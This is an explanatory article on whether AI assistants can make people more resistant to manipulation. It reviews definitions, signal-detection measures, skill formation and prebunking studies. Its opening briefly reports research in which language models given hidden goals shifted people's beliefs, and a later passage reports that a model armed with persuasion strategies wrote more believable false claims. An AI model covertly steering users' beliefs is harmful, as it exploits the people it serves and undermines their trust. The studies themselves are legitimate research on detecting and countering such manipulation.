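# Can AI assistants strengthen rather than erode people's resistance to manipulation?

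## What would it mean for an assistant to make someone harder to manipulate?

AI assistants are chat programs that run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text. People use them to check claims, look over a suspicious email or test an argument. An assistant can also teach users to spot bad reasoning, or warn them when another AI is steering the conversation. Resistance to manipulation is a person's ability to notice such steering, keep a sound belief despite it, and avoid acting on it. Researchers do not yet agree on whether assistants strengthen or weaken that ability.

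The same technology can also manipulate people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. They found that a model with a hidden goal could change people's beliefs and behaviour, though the effects varied by topic (public policy, finance and health) and country.

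An assistant might work like a spam filter, catching attempts at manipulation only while it is switched on. It might also teach its user something that lasts. That could be better judgement or a general habit of disbelief, and many tests cannot distinguish between the two.

### Persuasion, manipulation and misinformation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. A friend who shows someone two electricity bills to argue for switching suppliers is persuading them with reasons they can see and check. Akbulut and colleagues call this rational persuasion, and on their account it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny.

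Manipulation is persuasion that works by hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in judgement, rather than by giving the person reasons to weigh. A financial adviser who poses as neutral but mentions only the funds that pay him a commission is manipulating his client, even if everything he says is true.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the sender intends. A neighbour who believes a false message that the tap water is unsafe and forwards it is spreading misinformation, but she is not manipulating anyone.

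Manipulation and misinformation overlap in cases such as a scammer's lie, but only partly, and people need different skills to resist each. Checking facts would not expose an adviser who manipulates with true statements, and someone good at spotting manipulative tactics would still miss a neighbour's honest mistake. In one experimental condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal but forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive. A test using true and false headlines would capture little of what that model was doing.

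Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure. Each family has trouble with ordinary cases. If manipulation must be covert, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the target usually knows what is happening. Defining manipulation as trickery fits Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions, but fits peer pressure badly. Defining it as pressure covers emotional blackmail but not misdirection. In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined two of these ideas, proposing that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on the target's supposed weakness. A definition based on hidden aims or exploited weaknesses has the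 same either-or form. It covers more cases than its rivals but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

Resistance to manipulation is different from resistance to persuasion, wherever one draws the line between the two. Someone whom no argument can persuade is hard to manipulate, but would also reject good evidence, so an assistant that made people this way would harm them.

### Recognising, believing and acting

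People can resist manipulation by recognising the trick, by not changing their beliefs, or by not doing what the manipulator wants. Success at one does not guarantee the others. A son may recognise his mother's guilt trip and still cancel his holiday. A shopper may miss the trick in a sales pitch but stay unmoved because she already knows the product. A man may disbelieve the fundraiser at his door but still give him ten euros to make him leave.

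Phishing emails pose as legitimate mail to steal passwords or money. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) found that people performed differently when judging these emails than when deciding how to respond to them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which people recognised manipulation without changing their behaviour, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A quiz on manipulation techniques therefore tests whether people recognise them, but does not show how they would respond.

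Belief and behaviour also need separate measures. Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then asked them for two commitments, one in principle and one of money. They call the resulting shift "persuasive efficacy" and avoid calling it "manipulative", because people may have responded to honest arguments as well as to tricks. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people shifted. A smaller shift in belief is therefore good only if people had good reason to resist.

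### Discernment and response bias

Discernment is the ability to tell true or honest content from false or manipulative content. Response bias is a tendency to call things false (or true) regardless of whether they are. Both affect how many falsehoods a person catches, so a count of caught falsehoods cannot separate them.

Researchers separate discernment from response bias with signal detection theory, which began in studies of perception. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a framework for decisions from noisy evidence, such as whether a medical test indicates disease or whether a defendant is guilty. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues apply it to headlines in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. False headlines tend to seem more false to a reader than true ones, but some true headlines seem more false than some false ones,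 so the reader's impressions of the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The reader sets a threshold and calls every headline beyond it false. Discernment is the distance between the two curves, and response bias is the position of the threshold.

Two percentages are enough to calculate both. Let H be the share of false headlines that a person calls false, and F the share of true headlines that the person also calls false. Then

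d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25, and 40% becomes about −0.25. A higher d′ ("d-prime") means better discernment, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. A c of 0 means no leaning toward calling things true or false. With H and F defined as they are here, a negative c means a greater readiness to call things false.

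Suppose a group of people catch 60% of false headlines and wrongly reject 40% of true ones. Some then take training A and the rest take training B.

| | H: false headlines called false | F: true headlines called false | d′ | c | Correct answers, if half the headlines are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% |
| After training A | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
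| After training B | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 | 59% |

For training B, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(57%) is about 0.18. Their difference gives a d′ of 0.50, and the negative of their average gives a c of −0.43. People who took training B catch more falsehoods than people who took training A, so they would score higher on a test that contained only false headlines. But they tell true from false no better than they did before the training. Their threshold has moved, so they call more headlines false, whether or not the headlines are true. Training A doubled discernment without moving the threshold.

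B does more harm when falsehoods are rare. If 10 of 100 headlines are false, people reject 6 of the false ones and 36 of the 90 true ones before training. After B, they reject 7 or 8 of the false ones and about 51 of the true ones, so they catch one or two more falsehoods but also reject about 15 more true headlines.

The simple formulas for d′ and c assume that both bell curves have the same spread. They fail for perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite. One common fix replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines of that kind, so a perfect score on 20 headlines counts as 97.5%. The sign of c depends on what the researcher counts as a hit. For Batailler and colleagues, a hit is real news that people call real, which changes B's c from −0.43 to +0.43 and leaves d′ unchanged.

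A shift in c can be reasonable. Someone who receives a lot of fraudulent email, and who would lose a great deal from one wrong click, may be right to distrust more messages even if they miss some genuine ones. Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common the falsehoods are and how much harm each kind of error does. Extra caution is still different from better judgement, and an assistant's maker should not claim otherwise.

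More suspicion is probably the wrong remedy for most people. The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, a summary of work by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski with Lea Nahon and Nyx Ng, reports that people are quite good at telling true from false information, and that bias more often makes them doubt truths than believe falsehoods. Much of that bias is partisan. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a third factor to discernment and the overall threshold: myside bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's views and reject what does not. A person can have an overall c of 0 and still accept every story that flatters their own party while rejecting those that flatter the other.

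Survey data suggest that discernment and bias vary separately in practice, not just in the formulas. In *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*, Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) asked people in several countries to judge pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements. Newspaper readers showed better discernment on both kinds. Social media use was not linked to discernment, but it was linked to more balanced evaluations. These correlations cannot show that newspapers improve judgement, but a single "susceptibility" score would have hidden the pattern.

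This is the distinction that matters most for prebunking, which prepares people in advance for misleading claims or techniques.

### Judging with the assistant and judging without it

Assisted performance is how well people judge while the AI is available, and unassisted performance is how well they judge new cases without it. A person who pastes every dubious message into a good assistant may have excellent assisted performance but have learned nothing.

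Psychologists have for decades made a similar distinction between learning and performance. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork (2015) define learning as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer, and performance as the temporary fluctuations a teacher can observe during or right after practice. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years. Transfer means applying them in situations that differ from the training.

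People can keep learning after their performance stops improving. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment in which William Krueger had two groups study lists of words until they could recall every one. One group stopped there, while the other did the same number of trials again and recalled more words on tests up to 28 days later. Performance can also overstate learning. Practising the same thing over and over usually raises scores during the session, but spreading practice out usually does more for lasting skill. Learners tend to mistake smooth performance for learning and often prefer the worse method. A user's feeling that an assistant has made them wiser is therefore weak evidence that it has.

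Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the distinction into symbols for AI use. Y is the immediate output, for instance the verdict on a message that a user reaches with an assistant's help. K₀ and K₁ are the user's unassisted capability before and after a period of use, and the change is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Y can rise whether ΔK is positive, zero or negative, so the quality of the joint work doesn't show how the person was affected. Fan also points out that recalling things from memory, monitoring one's own reasoning and correcting errors feel like struggle but are part of how skill forms. An assistant that takes over those steps by default may remove the practice along with the effort. Psychologists call handing over such steps cognitive offloading, and it results in deskilling when it makes people lose an ability or keeps them from acquiring one.

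Assisted performance still has value, because a person who always has a reliable assistant at hand is better off for its help. But manipulation also happens on the phone, at the front door and at the dinner table, where people usually aren't consulting an AI, and sometimes the AI itself is the manipulator.

### Boosts, nudges and guards

Behavioural scientists distinguish boosts, which build an ability, from nudges, which work around its absence. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define a boost as an intervention that targets people's competences so that they can make better choices of their own. A nudge steers behaviour by changing the setting of a choice, without forbidding any option or altering the financial incentives much. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan, for example, relies on inertia and works whether or not the employee understands pensions.

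Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose a practical way to distinguish nudges from boosts, which is to remove the intervention and see whether its effect lasts. If behaviour reverts, the intervention was probably a nudge; if the change persists, it was more likely a boost. They add that a repeated nudge may leave a routine behind and so become a boost by accident. An assistant that flags dubious claims every day might have this effect on its user, but finding out would require testing the user after the assistant is removed.

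Some boosts are also short-lived. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) illustrates this with a doctor who needs to know how likely a patient with certain symptoms is to have sepsis. Of 100 walk-in patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of those show the symptoms. Of the 90 without sepsis, 9 show the same symptoms. These counts make it easy to see that 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47%, have sepsis. A health authority that presents the numbers this way gives a short-term boost, which helps with this one question. Training people to convert percentages into such counts themselves aims at a long-term boost, which they can use for any other test result.

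For assistants, it is useful to distinguish long-term boosts, which last, from guards, which protect only while they are present. A verdict on a headline and a warning label in a chat window are guards unless something remains afterwards. Teaching a user lateral reading, the fact-checker's habit of searching for what others say about a source, is an attempt at a boost. Boosts require much more of users than guards do, and Herzog and Hertwig consider them unlikely to work for people who lack the ability or motivation to learn.

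The suspicion that training B produced could last for years and would then easily pass the removal test. But a lasting effect counts as greater resistance to manipulation only if it includes discernment.

### What a convincing study needs

To show that an assistant has made people harder to manipulate, a study needs five features.

- A comparison group. People can improve simply because they have met the test before, or because a topic has been in the news. The best comparison group spends the same time on something similar without the ingredient under test.
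- New test items. If the headlines at the end are the ones the assistant discussed, a good memory is enough to score well. New examples of a familiar trick are a modest test of transfer, and unfamiliar topics and tricks are a harder one.
- No AI at the test. Otherwise the score mixes the person's judgement with the machine's.
- A delay. A test straight after training measures performance in the psychologists' sense. Weeks or months are more informative than hours.
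- True as well as false items. Without them a researcher cannot calculate F, and so cannot tell training A from training B. For manipulation, the counterpart is honest persuasion, which participants should still be willing to accept.

Even large records of everyday AI use cannot replace such studies. Fan points out that logs of millions of conversations show tasks and outputs but not what users can later do alone, while most controlled experiments that measure unassisted ability have no more than about a thousand participants. For general-purpose assistants, Fan found no study at any meaningful scale that linked people's own conversations to how well they could later remember what they learned and apply it to new problems without AI help.

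## Does prebunking sharpen judgement or only make people suspicious?

The usual form of prebunking is psychological inoculation, which takes its name from vaccination. People are shown a weakened version of a misleading argument in the hope that they will then resist a stronger one. Assistants could give such lessons cheaply to anyone who wanted them. Researchers broadly agree that people believe fewer falsehoods straight after a lesson, but disagree about whether those people have learned to tell false from true or have only become harder to convince of anything.

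### From toothbrushing to conspiracy theories

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. A few American prisoners of war had chosen to stay with their captors after the Korean War, and many people at home blamed brainwashing. McGuire wanted to know how a belief could survive that kind of pressure. He worked with "cultural truisms", beliefs that people accept without thinking about them, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth every day. Because hardly anyone has heard an argument against toothbrushing, people are usually unprepared to answer one.

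McGuire's experiments compared two ways of preparing people for an attack on such a belief. A supportive message gave them more reasons to hold it. An inoculating message raised some arguments against it and refuted them. When a stronger attack followed, inoculation protected the belief better, even against arguments the message had not mentioned. McGuire thought that the weak attack motivates people to defend their belief by showing them it is vulnerable, and that the refutation gives them material and practice for doing so. Later experiments have confirmed the advantage over supportive messages, but have given less support to the idea that inoculation works by making people feel threatened.

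McGuire measured whether people kept a belief, regardless of its merits. The same procedure could protect a false belief from good evidence, so the original theory gives no reason to expect better discernment. When researchers apply the theory to misinformation, any improvement in discernment has to come from what they teach.

Modern inoculations keep the warning and the advance refutation. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a climate change study that used both. The researchers first warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change. They then gave participants facts and arguments against the misinformation before showing it to them at full strength. This preparation partly protected them. The refutation weakens the dose because people meet the misleading claim together with its answer.

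In the American Psychological Association consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) distinguish passive prebunking lessons, which supply the counterarguments, from active ones, which require people to produce their own, often in a game or quiz. Few studies have compared the two directly.

A lesson about one false climate claim does little to protect people against a false claim about vaccines, and nobody can refute a claim before it has been made. Many researchers have therefore moved from refuting single claims to teaching people to recognise techniques that recur across them, such as scapegoating or conspiratorial reasoning. This training can also help with misleading content that a fact-checker could not call false. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of a *Chicago Tribune*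 headline saying that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. That was true, but the headline implied that the vaccine killed him, and there was no evidence for that at the time.

The weakness of this approach is that honest people use many of the same techniques. A charity responding to a real famine will use emotional language, and a doctor recommending a real treatment will appeal to authority. People who have learned to treat these techniques as warning signs may reject both. How much the lesson helps them depends on how much more often manipulators use the technique than honest speakers do.

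### A game and a ninety-second video

Bad News is a browser game in which the player runs a fake-news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. A player whose credibility meter falls to zero loses. Players choose which invented stories to share and earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. It is a form of active inoculation because players practise the techniques themselves.

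In the game's first large test, its creators Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden asked players to rate the reliability of five headlines before and after playing. Ratings of the three invented headlines fell, while ratings of the two true ones barely changed. The test had no control group.

Videos require less effort from people. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique, and shows it in a harmless, funny example, such as one from the cartoon *Family Guy* for incoherence.

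The team tested the videos in five experiments with 5,416 Americans. Half watched an inoculation video and half a neutral one, and everyone then rated ten social media posts. Each post appeared at random in either a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar content and length, so the researchers could see whether the inoculation videos had made viewers suspicious of both.

Viewers became better at recognising the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations (d) depending on the video. They improved less at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.32) and in what they said they would share (0.10 to 0.22), so recognising a technique is evidently easier to teach than acting on it.

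The same team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, a random 30% of them saw a single test question about which manipulation technique a headline contained. One headline presented better schools and action on street crime as the only two choices. The comparison group consisted of demographically similar users who had not seen the videos.

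Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better by h = 0.09, where h measures the difference between two percentages. If about half of people would otherwise have answered correctly, that is a gain of four or five percentage points. The effect was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

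The trial is valuable because it reached people who had not signed up for an experiment, but it cannot show whether prebunking sharpens judgement or only makes people suspicious, because every test headline contained a manipulation technique. Someone who had just watched a video about false dichotomies and now saw them everywhere would have scored well. Only a small minority responded, with viewers giving 11,432 answers out of about 290,000 people (30% of 967,000). Beth Goldberg, a co-author, worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which owns YouTube.

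### The evidence for suspicion

The sharpest criticism came from *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), which reanalysed data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. It pointed out that one paper had not reported the ratings of true headlines and another had left them out of its main analysis. Without those ratings, nobody can tell whether players got better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones or just became more suspicious of all headlines.

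Their measure of discernment was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect discernment.

Most earlier researchers had compared average ratings, which Higham and his colleagues argue can mislead. Suppose a woman rates two true headlines 5 and 4 out of 7, and two false ones 4 and 3. Her averages differ by one point. After a lesson she uses the ends of the scale more freely, rating the true headlines 7 and 4 and the false ones 4 and 1. Her averages now differ by three points, but she still puts the headlines in the same order. Her AUC depends only on that order, so it is 0.875 both times.

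The table gives some of Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's results. Their bias score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a stronger tendency to call headlines false.

| Group | People | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, first website test | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, randomised experiment | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
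| Tetris, same experiment | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bad News, later website test, headline set A | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Bad News, same test, headline set B | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Go Viral!, website test | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Discernment did improve slightly in the largest sample (d = 0.17). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham discount this because the two true headlines in that test were so familiar. One said that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border, and the other that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players already rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and the game was unlikely to make anyone doubt such well-known news. The invented headlines, such as one about a pay dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*, were easier to doubt.

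The randomised experiment used more obscure true headlines, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. The game did not significantly improve players' discernment, but it made them more likely to call headlines false. Tetris players changed much less.

This is good evidence that Bad News can make people more suspicious, but weaker evidence that the game teaches nothing else. Each of the 96 players rated only three true headlines, so the measure is noisy, and the AUC rose slightly in every Bad News group in the table. Samples like these could miss a small real gain. The paper's statistical test did favour no change in the randomised experiment, by about six to one, but it was close to undecided for headline set A.

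Van der Linden and colleagues, who defend inoculation, suggest that the suspicion may come from how researchers design their tests, because people can grow more sceptical when a test contains more false items than true ones. The randomised experiment had 18 false headlines and three true ones. But the Tetris players saw the same headlines and did not shift in the same way, so the imbalance alone cannot explain the suspicion.

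They also reply that some extra doubt may be healthy, since even reputable outlets use clickbait and sensationalism. That is a reasonable case for doubting a true headline with a misleading slant, but it doesn't justify doubting a plain report of the Super Bowl ratings.

Other common remedies can also lower belief in true content. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, studied 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. All participants except a control group saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated true and false claims.

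In the US, fact-checks that stressed who had made a false claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true claims by 0.11. Discernment still improved because belief in false claims fell more. In both the US and Poland, tips on spotting biased news made people doubt true claims without significantly reducing belief in false ones. In Poland, discernment worsened after people saw news coverage that gave no sense of how rare misinformation is. The results in Hong Kong were not significant.

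Hoes and colleagues find this worrying because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. Inoculation might carry the same risk, but their experiment did not test this because it did not include an inoculation game or video.

### The reply, and the other large studies

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) answered the criticism with a larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covered 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither increased response bias.

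Two of the five authors have a stake in the answer. Van der Linden co-created Bad News, and he and Stephan Lewandowsky helped develop the inoculation videos. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, credits the team with open data, open code and preregistration, and says the result moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. But he cautions that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Adding more of them would not remove any flaw they shared, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot. He also mistakenly counts the work by Hoes and colleagues as an independent test of inoculation.

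The two reanalyses are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analysed only games, often with just two or three true headlines per person. Simchon and colleagues also included videos and pooled more people, 37,025 in all, which may be enough to detect a small gain in discernment that smaller studies could not establish. The disagreement about bias is harder to explain, because the suspicion in several of the Bad News studies was not just noise. But an average over 33 experiments can be close to zero even if some lessons, tested on certain headlines, make people more suspicious.

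*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies from 2020 to 2024 with 85,373 participants. Inoculation lowered the credibility of misleading content by d = 0.35, so the average trained person would disbelieve it more than about 64% of untrained people do. It also lowered people's stated willingness to share such content by d = 0.23. Because these figures cover only misleading content, they don't show whether people's judgement improved or they just became more suspicious.

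*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, which covers 42 studies, is more useful here. It reports almost the same fall in the credibility of misinformation (0.36) and a rise of 0.20 in the credibility of real information. General suspicion would have lowered the credibility of real information too. Unlike the other review, it found no reliable effect on willingness to share misinformation.

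*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a large experiment in which an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action (0.11). It did not improve their judgement of false statements in favour of climate action, or meaningfully change their judgement of true statements on either side.

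Interventions other than inoculation also work. *Combating misinformation* reports a "megastudy", a large experiment that compares many interventions under identical conditions. It tested nine, including inoculation, accuracy nudges, digital literacy tips and debunking, on 33,233 Americans, using true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of the interventions improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. Because these interventions rely on different psychological mechanisms, an improvement after inoculation does not show that McGuire's theory explains it.

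### The playbook experiment

If people come to treat persuasive language as a sign of falsehood, one remedy is to tell them that it isn't. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) tested a milder version of this. Training against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when they combined it with an accuracy prompt, which reminds people to consider whether content is true. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, but went further. In their lesson on the persuasion strategies of misinformation, they stated explicitly that a strategy shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether it is true.

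Guo and colleagues also used AI to decide what to teach, whereas earlier trainers had picked their techniques by hand. They took 214,646 claims in 51 languages that 236 fact-checking organisations had examined between 2019 and 2024. The LLM GPT-4o listed up to five persuasive tactics in each claim, which produced about 28,000 different labels. Two researchers merged these into 48 strategies and sorted them into 13 groups.

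Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and fear appeared together more often than expected by chance.

Such a map describes how misinformation persuades, but it doesn't show which strategies distinguish misinformation from true claims, because fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims as true. If honest news stories cite authorities just as often, knowing that 65% of these claims do so doesn't help people tell the two apart. The lesson therefore needs the added statement about strategies and truth.

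The researchers first tested the lesson on LLMs. They had GPT-4o-mini play American adults and rate claims about events after its training data ended. Without a lesson, it rated true claims 0.77 points more believable than false ones on a seven-point scale. With the full lesson, the gap was 2.06 points.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse when taught only the strategies than with no lesson, on claims about which it reported no factual knowledge. The gap between its belief in true claims and its belief in false ones shrank from 0.88 to 0.44, because it came to believe true claims less and false claims no less. When it was also told that a strategy is not proof of falsehood, the gap widened to 1.96.

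The experiment, run in July 2026, randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. One group received no briefing, one an accuracy prompt, one a briefing on the strategies alone, one only the statement that the presence of a strategy doesn't prove a claim false, and one the full briefing. Both strategy briefings explained the 13 groups of strategies, how common each was and which tended to occur together. Participants then practised on three claims and received feedback.

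All participants then rated 20 new claims, 13 false and seven true. GPT-4o wrote the false claims, and the researchers took the true ones from news outlets and official sources. Participants also reported how familiar they had been with each claim's topic. The main outcome was the discernment gap, the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

| Outcome | Full briefing compared with none | Status of the test |
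|---|---|---|
| Discernment gap, all claims | +0.23 points (d = 0.15) | Main test, not significant (p = 0.39) |
| AUC, all claims | 0.76 to 0.80 | Secondary, p = 0.047 |
| Discernment gap, unfamiliar claims | +0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) | Secondary |
| Discernment gap, familiar claims | +0.04 points (−0.43 to 0.50) | Secondary |
| Belief in true claims | Practically unchanged | Equivalent within 0.3 standard deviations |
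| Belief in false claims | −0.23 points (−0.45 to −0.01) | Exploratory |

The briefing did not produce a significant improvement on its main test, but it may still have had an effect. With about 150 people in each group, an experiment like this has a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations would take around 700 people per group.

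The AUC result was more favourable, and AUC is the measure Higham and colleagues recommend. If the two bell curves have equal spread, a rise in AUC from 0.76 to 0.80 raises d′ from about 1.0 to 1.2. Someone with no response bias who judges equal numbers of true and false claims would then get about three more right in every hundred.

The result for unfamiliar claims is the most interesting, but it also requires the most caution. Guo and colleagues had planned the analysis in advance, and they found strong evidence that the effect of the briefings depended on familiarity (p = 0.0004). It also makes sense that people rely on style when they know nothing about the facts. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing might have changed which claims they called familiar. The interval for the gain is also wide, from almost zero to 0.80 points.

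More people dropped out of the two strategy groups (15%) than out of the others (8%), so those who stayed may have been more motivated. Because an LLM wrote every false claim, the result may not carry over to misinformation written by people.

The findings on suspicion are firmer. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. The test could rule out only losses larger than 0.3 standard deviations, but the averages show no sign of a smaller one. Unlike Gemini, people who learned the strategies without the added statement did not become measurably more suspicious of true claims, so this experiment does not show that people need the statement. The accuracy prompt alone did not improve discernment.

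The same lesson widened the gap by 1.29 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 0.23 for people. Someone who only wants the best verdict on a new claim might therefore do better to give the lesson to the assistant than to take it themselves. Attackers can also use this knowledge. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the strategies and asked it to write false claims, simulated readers rated those claims somewhat more believable, so the team has restricted access to the materials.

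### What people gain straight away

Many experiments have shown that immediately after prebunking, people find misleading content less credible and are better at naming the techniques they have just learned. Their discernment probably improves too, at least after the videos, though the gain is small and much of the evidence comes from people who design the lessons. Whether Bad News improves discernment remains doubtful, because the result depends heavily on which true headlines the researchers chose.

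Some lessons do make people more suspicious, but this side effect can be avoided. The playbook briefing did not reduce belief in true claims, and the review of 42 studies found that such belief rose. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite research in which feedback on people's answers counteracted unwanted scepticism. An assistant could give that feedback after every answer. It could also mix honest appeals to fear or authority with manipulative ones, so that learners had to judge whether each claim deserved belief instead of rejecting whatever sounded persuasive.

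## How long does the protection last?

Researchers measured most of the gains from prebunking within minutes of the lesson. But someone who watches a video about scapegoating today may not see a post that uses it until next month. After a single short lesson, the effect usually shrinks within days or weeks. Practice and reminders can slow the loss. The best evidence of an effect lasting months comes from a school course with six hours of classes.

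### Five experiments over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that tracked this decay in 11,759 Americans. The researchers taught the lesson through a text, a game or a short video, and tested participants at times ranging from straight afterwards to about a month later. Some participants also had a booster after eight or nine days, which repeated the lesson or reminded them of it.

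The text experiment used a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused global warming. Participants first read a message that explained the scientific consensus and warned of misinformation about it, or did a word-sorting task instead. They saw the petition immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later. Then they estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate (the correct answer is 97%). Without the message, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. When people read the message just before the petition, their average estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

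The table shows how far people who had taken each lesson differed from a control group, in standard deviations (d).

| Lesson | What the test measured | Straight after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate change | Estimate of agreement among scientists | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | Distrust of misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
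| Video on emotional language (last experiment) | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days. If it had kept halving at that rate, only about 0.07 would have been left at day 29, but 0.28 remained. The loss was therefore fastest at the start, much like the forgetting curve Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885. Some inoculation researchers had expected protection to grow over the first few days as people absorbed the lesson.

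People who read the text had an easier test than people given the other lessons. They read about the scientific consensus and were then asked about it, so much of the lasting effect could come from remembering a fact. The evidence for the text's booster is also weaker than it appears in the table. People who read the text twice did better at day 29 than people who read it once, but the difference (0.19) was not statistically significant.

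The effect of Bad News faded faster. After nine days it was no longer statistically significant, but the experiment had only about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, and the result is compatible with anything from no effect to one of 0.50. The booster, a five-minute version of the game in which players revised three techniques of their choice, helped them remember the original game but did not clearly restore their distrust of misleading posts. The analysis covered only misleading posts, so it cannot show whether players had lost some discernment or just some suspicion.

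The three video experiments used a lesson on emotionally manipulative language. A 30-second version worked as well as one lasting 1 minute 48 seconds. Maertens and colleagues report that, without a booster, the effect was no longer statistically significant within two weeks.

The last experiment compared different boosters. All 2,220 participants rated ten social media posts straight after the first video and again at day 29. The researchers measured how much more manipulative people found the manipulative posts than the neutral ones, so suspicion of all posts would not have raised the score. At day nine, people who had seen the lesson watched one of four further videos:

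- The original lesson again. Their effect at day 29 was 0.25.
- A threat booster, which used emotional music and warned of manipulation online but did not explain how it works. Their effect was 0.26.
- A memory booster, which explained the techniques again without the music or the warning. Their effect was 0.44.
- A neutral video, so that they had no booster at all. Their effect was 0.23.

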